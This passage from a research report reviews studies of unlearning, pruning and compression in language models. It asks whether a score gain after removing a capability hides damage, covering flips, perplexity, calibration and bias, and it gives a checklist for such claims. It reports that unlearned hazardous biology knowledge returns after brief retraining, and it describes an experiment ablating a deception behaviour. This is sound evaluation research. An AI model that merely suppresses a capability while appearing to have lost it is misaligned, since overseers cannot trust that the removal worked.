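Only the direct trial has successfully predicted gains, and it does so by making the removal and observing the result. Those gains may not be side benefits, because nobody knows which capability the removed heads served. None of these studies used any of the other five methods to predict a side benefit that a later removal confirmed.

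Gradients and task-layer vectors are the most promising predictors, because both can be positive or negative. To test the vectors, researchers could choose a layer using only algebra questions and see whether switching it off improves geometry. To test gradients, they could record a signed forecast for each head and task, then switch off each head and count how often the forecast gains appeared on new questions.

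Until a test shows that side benefits can be predicted, the safest choice is to make the removal and measure its effects, which is easy when the removal is an ablation that can be undone. If the removal changes a share c of the answers, detecting a gain of size d at three standard errors takes about 9c/d² questions. When a tenth of the answers change, a five-point gain requires about 360 questions and a two-point gain about 2,250.

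## Can a better score hide damage?

A large enough test can show that a score rose after a removal, but the model may still have become worse. It may have lost an ability that the benchmark doesn't test, or it may now get many questions wrong that it used to get right. It may have changed only the form of its answers or its preference for one option. Its confidence may also have become a poor guide to which answers are right.

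Most of the evidence comes from unlearning and compression. Compression reduces the computing resources needed to run a model by storing its weights less precisely or deleting some of them. It shows how much a model can change while its score stays the same, although it doesn't target a particular capability.

### Losses outside the benchmark

*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) tests two methods for making Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn biology. RMU scrambles activations on the unwanted text, while LLMU combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing predictions on other text. The model's score on MMLU's multiple-choice questions about subjects other than biology fell from 64.1% to 60.7% with LLMU and to 54.6% with RMU. LLMU seemed to do less harm by that measure, but it raised perplexity on web text from 13.6 to 2,870, while RMU raised it to only 38.6. A model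 can answer multiple-choice questions fairly well while predicting ordinary text very badly, because each answer is only one letter.

Perplexity is an average, so it can miss damage too. Suppose a model gives each of two correct words a probability of 0.4, and an edit changes these to 0.8 and 0.2. Perplexity stays at 2.5 because the product of the probabilities is unchanged. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) found that compression can harm a model's internal features without a matching change in perplexity. When perplexity does rise, as it did after the curvature edit to OLMo-2, the rise doesn't show which abilities suffered.

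In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for harmless questions that a model could answer before unlearning but not afterwards. They took keywords from the harmful text and had a language model write harmless questions around them. If the text explained how to mix an explosive, for example, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. In the paper's leading example, 75.2% of the answers received the lowest grade, which usually meant the answer was incomplete or meaningless.

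They then trained a model to write questions on a wider range of topics, rewarding it when the unlearned model replied with gibberish. The failure rate on these questions reached 98.7%, but it is a poor guide to ordinary use because the researchers kept only questions that had already produced the worst answers. The 75.2% rate is better evidence because they wrote those questions without using the unlearned model.

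A fixed set of tests can find only the losses that someone thought to look for. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, automate the search:

1. The original and altered models write free-form responses to the same prompts, which the researchers have grouped by topic.
2. A language model reads about 20 pairs of responses from one group and describes a difference between the two models.
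3. Another language model reads new responses without knowing which model wrote them, and scores how well each fits the description.
4. The difference counts as a finding if these scores separate the two models reliably, after a correction for the number of differences tested.

They applied this to a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They had no findings in 135 groups of prompts about personality and values, and about ten in 50 groups that mostly asked for text about named people and things. The altered model left more blanks, made more factual errors and gave vaguer descriptions. The effect was mild, with AUCs no higher than 0.644, where 0.5 is chance. The study had no control model trained for as long on unrelated text, so some of the damage may come from extra training of any kind.

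The same method revealed clearer damage in Llama 3 8B after ten edits to individual facts. The edited model drifted into writing about Soviet and Albanian politics and described entertainers as political figures. One of the edits was about Tirana, the capital of Albania. Yet the model's scores on a fixed yes-or-no personality test hardly changed.

Unlearning can also distort the probabilities of particular words. In *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025), the researchers taught models facts about invented authors and then made them unlearn a tenth of these facts. They also trained a comparison model without that tenth. In unrelated Wikipedia passages, they measured the probabilities of words that also occurred in the forgotten answers. After unlearning with NPO, these probabilities were 0.12 lower on average than in the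 comparison model, and some fell from nearly 1 to nearly 0. A model that unlearns that John Doe is a carpenter should still be able to write "carpenter" in a passage about someone else.

NPO also left clues to the forgotten answers. In 84 multiple-choice questions, the model often gave the correct option the lowest probability, especially when that probability was close to zero. A model that had never learned the facts would rank the correct option last only as often as expected by chance. A score far below chance on the removed capability is therefore a warning sign, as it was when SCALPEL cut accuracy in mathematics from 100% to zero. Scholten and colleagues avoided both problems by training the model on its own sampled answers instead of lowering the probability of the correct ones.

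### Right answers that become wrong

In the invented example that opened this report's discussion of side benefits, removing French raised the model's arithmetic score from 60% to 66% on 1,000 questions. The model got 60 more answers right overall, but the scores don't show how many answers changed. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) shows that the share of questions two models both get right can be as high as the lower of their scores and as low as the sum of their scores minus 100%. Here, the models before and after the removal could both be right on anywhere from 26% to 60% of the questions.

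| Case | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Right in both | Net gain | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes | 60 | 0 | 600 | 60 | 8 |
| Intermediate | 130 | 70 | 530 | 60 | 14 |
| Most changes | 400 | 340 | 260 | 60 | 27 |

The last column uses the earlier formula, the square root of the number of changed answers. In the bottom row, the model now gets more than half of the questions it used to answer correctly wrong, and the gain is only about two standard errors.

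In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) called such changes flips. In most of their tests, compression changed accuracy by at most two points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong. They also removed layers from the end of Llama 2 13B. Its MMLU accuracy barely changed at first, but flips rose almost in proportion to the number of layers removed.

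Dutta and colleagues explain that gains and losses nearly cancel out because wrong answers are easier to change than right ones. This offsets the fact that a disturbance can spoil a right answer in several ways but can correct a wrong one in only one way. On MMLU, Llama 2 70B's preferred option led the runner-up by 0.758 in probability when it was right, but by only 0.434 when it was wrong. One form of 4-bit compression changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. The researchers add that gains may sometimes outnumber losses, in which case a general disturbance could raise a score without removing anything harmful.

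In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) report an extreme case of cancellation. They compressed a 27-billion-weight model that chooses between fixed options and tested it on 31,275 questions. The number of correct answers fell by only six, but 436 right answers had become wrong and 430 wrong answers had become right.

They also counted how many answers change with the weights unchanged. Restarting the same software with the same settings changed up to 22 of 2,400 answers. Running questions in batches of eight instead of one at a time changed up to 15. A researcher who runs the intact and altered models under different conditions could mistake such changes for an effect of the removal.

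Counting flips, where a modified model prefers a different next token from the original, measures how much the model has changed but not whether it has improved. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared two ways of pruning Gemma-3-4B that caused flips about equally often. One lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

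When removing one capability is claimed to improve another, the most informative answers are the ones that changed from right to wrong. If they are scattered across all kinds of questions, the removal may only have disturbed the model. If most of them involve fractions, for example, the model has probably lost something specific that the total score doesn't show.

### A change in format or bias

In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers from five models, starting with the layer that changed its input least. In two of their tests, Rotten Tomatoes and SST-2, the model classifies text from film reviews as positive or negative, but the prompts are worded differently. The table shows accuracy before and after removing one attention layer.

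| Model | Rotten Tomatoes | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 62.3% → 78.0% | 49.4% → 49.1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 81.8% → 81.1% | 77.6% → 81.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.8% → 77.7% | 68.9% → 79.0% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 86.1% → 86.0% | 89.9% → 89.9% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 88.3% → 87.3% | 91.9% → 90.8% |

If Llama-2 had become better at judging film reviews, it should have improved on both tests. Mistral improved on one and got worse on the other. The tests have 1,066 and 872 questions, so these changes are far too large to be chance. But they look like changes in how each model responds to a particular prompt. Llama-2's score on SST-2 was also 49.1% with 4, 8, 12 and 16 layers removed, probably because it gave the same answer to every review.

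A model can be good at telling positive reviews from negative ones and still have low accuracy because it leans towards one answer. Suppose it answers "positive" whenever its score for a review is above zero, but all its scores are two points too low. It will call many positive reviews negative. An edit that adds two points to every score would raise accuracy without changing how the model ranks the reviews. AUC, here the chance that a positive review gets a higher score than a negative one, would stay the same.

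In *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation* (2026), pruning half of the model's MLP units lowered accuracy at a fixed threshold from 71.2% to 57.5%, but AUC fell only from 0.793 to 0.753. Most of the apparent loss came from a change in the scale of the scores, which a new threshold could largely correct. If pruning instead shifted the scores to suit the existing threshold better, accuracy would rise even if the model had not become more skilled. LASER's jump on epistemic reasoning could be an example, since the model may merely have switched its preferred answer.

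### Unreliable confidence

People may use a model's confidence to decide which answers to check, so a more accurate model can be less useful if its confidence becomes misleading. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers group answers by confidence and compute

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total. If a model is 90% confident in 100 answers and 70 of them are right, that group has a gap of 0.2.

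*Bits or permutations?* (2026) reports that 4-bit compression raised calibration error from 0.182 to 0.332 in a model with 0.6 billion weights. The model made more mistakes but remained about as confident. Tropeano and colleagues found that removing attention layers could change calibration error substantially even when accuracy stayed stable. Accuracy did not rise in either study, but the earlier example of a copy-suppressing head shows how accuracy on one test and overconfidence elsewhere could rise together.

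A lower calibration error is not always an improvement. Tropeano and colleagues found that the Qwen models became better calibrated on sentiment tests as they lost layers, possibly because their confidence and accuracy fell together. A model that is right half the time and always 50% confident has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are right. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) warns that average calibration measures can miss changes in how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers can measure this separation by calculating the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

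### Deletion and suppression

When explaining a gain, it matters whether the removed capability was deleted or only suppressed. The model would have to relearn a deleted capability, but a suppressed one may return after a little training, even on something else.

Doshi and Stickland tested this by training their unlearned models on general web text. The table shows accuracy on biology questions.

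| Model and method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After training on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 64.6% | 7.4% | 64.7% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 64.6% | 9.7% | 59.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, LLMU | 69.6% | 11.7% | 71.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 69.6% | 13.6% | 69.5% |

The extra training lasted 1,000 steps, but 100 were usually enough for a full recovery. General web text could hardly have taught the models so much biology so quickly, so most of the knowledge must have survived. Scores had originally dropped partly because questions went unanswered. After LLMU, Zephyr answered only about one question in six, and 47.2% of those answers were right.

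Kapelko (2025), in *Cyclic Ablation*, repeatedly removed and retrained one behaviour in DistilGPT-2, a model with 82 million weights: giving a false answer when the prompt asked for one. In each of ten rounds, Kapelko used a sparse autoencoder to find features that responded more to false statements than to true ones, deleted up to 50 of them, and then trained the model for five passes through a set of false statements. The measure of deception dropped after each deletion and recovered during training. Perplexity rose from 41.5 to 56.5 over the ten rounds.

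This is weak evidence for Kapelko's interpretation that deception is spread throughout the model. Training on false statements could teach the behaviour again even if the deletion had been complete. The measure also depends on how strongly features respond to false statements, not how often the model gives false answers. The deletions may not have caused the rise in perplexity, because most of it happened during retraining and there was no control that deleted random features.

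To interpret how fast a model relearns a capability, researchers need to know how fast a model that never had it would learn it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another, the oracle, on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's predictions on both languages until the two models behaved almost identically. They also trained a randomly initialized network to copy the same predictions. When they trained all three on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two, which learned it at about the same speed. They found the same pattern with multiplication and division.

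The formerly bilingual model still had weights shaped by Korean, while the new network had learned only from that model's outputs, which no longer contained much Korean. The two gave nearly the same outputs, so no test of their answers could have revealed this difference.

Distillation, which trains a new network on another model's outputs, also worked when Lee and colleagues started from models that had undergone ordinary unlearning, though less well when the unlearning had been poor. This suggests testing for suppression by distilling the unlearned model into a new network, training both on the removed material, and comparing how fast they learn. If the unlearned model learns much faster, it had probably kept part of the capability, and freed capacity is unlikely to explain a side benefit. The test alone can't show what caused the benefit, because the new network would copy the better answers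 whatever their cause.

Distillation takes nearly as much compute as training a model again, so Lee and colleagues also tried a version that takes less. It adds noise to the unlearned model's weights and then repairs the model by distillation. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one trained without the unwanted data, and took 60% to 80% of the compute to produce.

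### When a loss is acceptable

Some removals do little measurable harm. In Doshi and Stickland's experiments, Zephyr's scores on MMLU and a conversation test dropped only a little after RMU suppressed its hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. Its perplexity rose only from 7.90 to 8.49. The hazardous knowledge returned after training on web text, but that matters less if users can't retrain the model.

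A narrow loss may also be worth accepting. The image classifier that stopped reproducing its false labels lost nothing anyone wanted. If a developer wants a model only for arithmetic, poorer completions about celebrities may not matter. Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy alone might suffice when the benchmark closely matches the model's use. Since ablations are reversible, a developer could also switch off the harmful heads only for arithmetic questions, if the system can recognise those questions.

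This argument is sound when the developer knows how people will use the model. It is much weaker for a general assistant, because people will ask it things that no benchmark covers. Whether a test detects harm also depends on its size. Blagojevich and Sunderland calculate that even if none of 2,400 answers changes, the true rate of change could be as high as 0.15%, or 1,500 answers in a million.

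### How to check a claimed side benefit

The researcher should decide on the removal and the test questions before starting, because choosing the best of many results would inflate the gain. The checks below cover the main ways a higher score can mislead.

1. **Compare with random removals.** Remove equally large random sets of parts from the same layers. If the chosen removal were no different from the random ones, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of beating all of 19 random removals, but a 1 in 6 chance of beating all of five.

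2. **Test a wide set of tasks.** Include the removed capability, subjects close to it, unrelated subjects and free-form writing. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) suggests harmless tasks that share patterns with the forgotten answers, such as step-by-step instructions. Test the improved skill with at least two prompt formats, and check whether the model ranks right answers above wrong ones more often.

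3. **Measure perplexity on several kinds of ordinary text.** Also record how much the probabilities of individual words change, because rises and falls can cancel out in the average.

4. **Count flipped answers.** Report how many became right and how many became wrong, and read a sample of the losses. Run the intact model twice under the same conditions to see how many answers change without any removal.

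5. **Check calibration.** Report the calibration error and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, for both the intact and altered models.

6. **Retest after brief further training.** Train the intact and altered models for the same number of steps on text unrelated to either skill. For an ablation, keep the part switched off, and remember that other parts may compensate through self-repair. If the removed capability returns but the gain remains, the gain probably didn't depend on losing that capability. If the capability returns and the gain disappears, the two are probably linked, and the gain may last only while the capability is suppressed. If the capability stays away, a comparison with a distilled copy can help show whether the model has really lost it.
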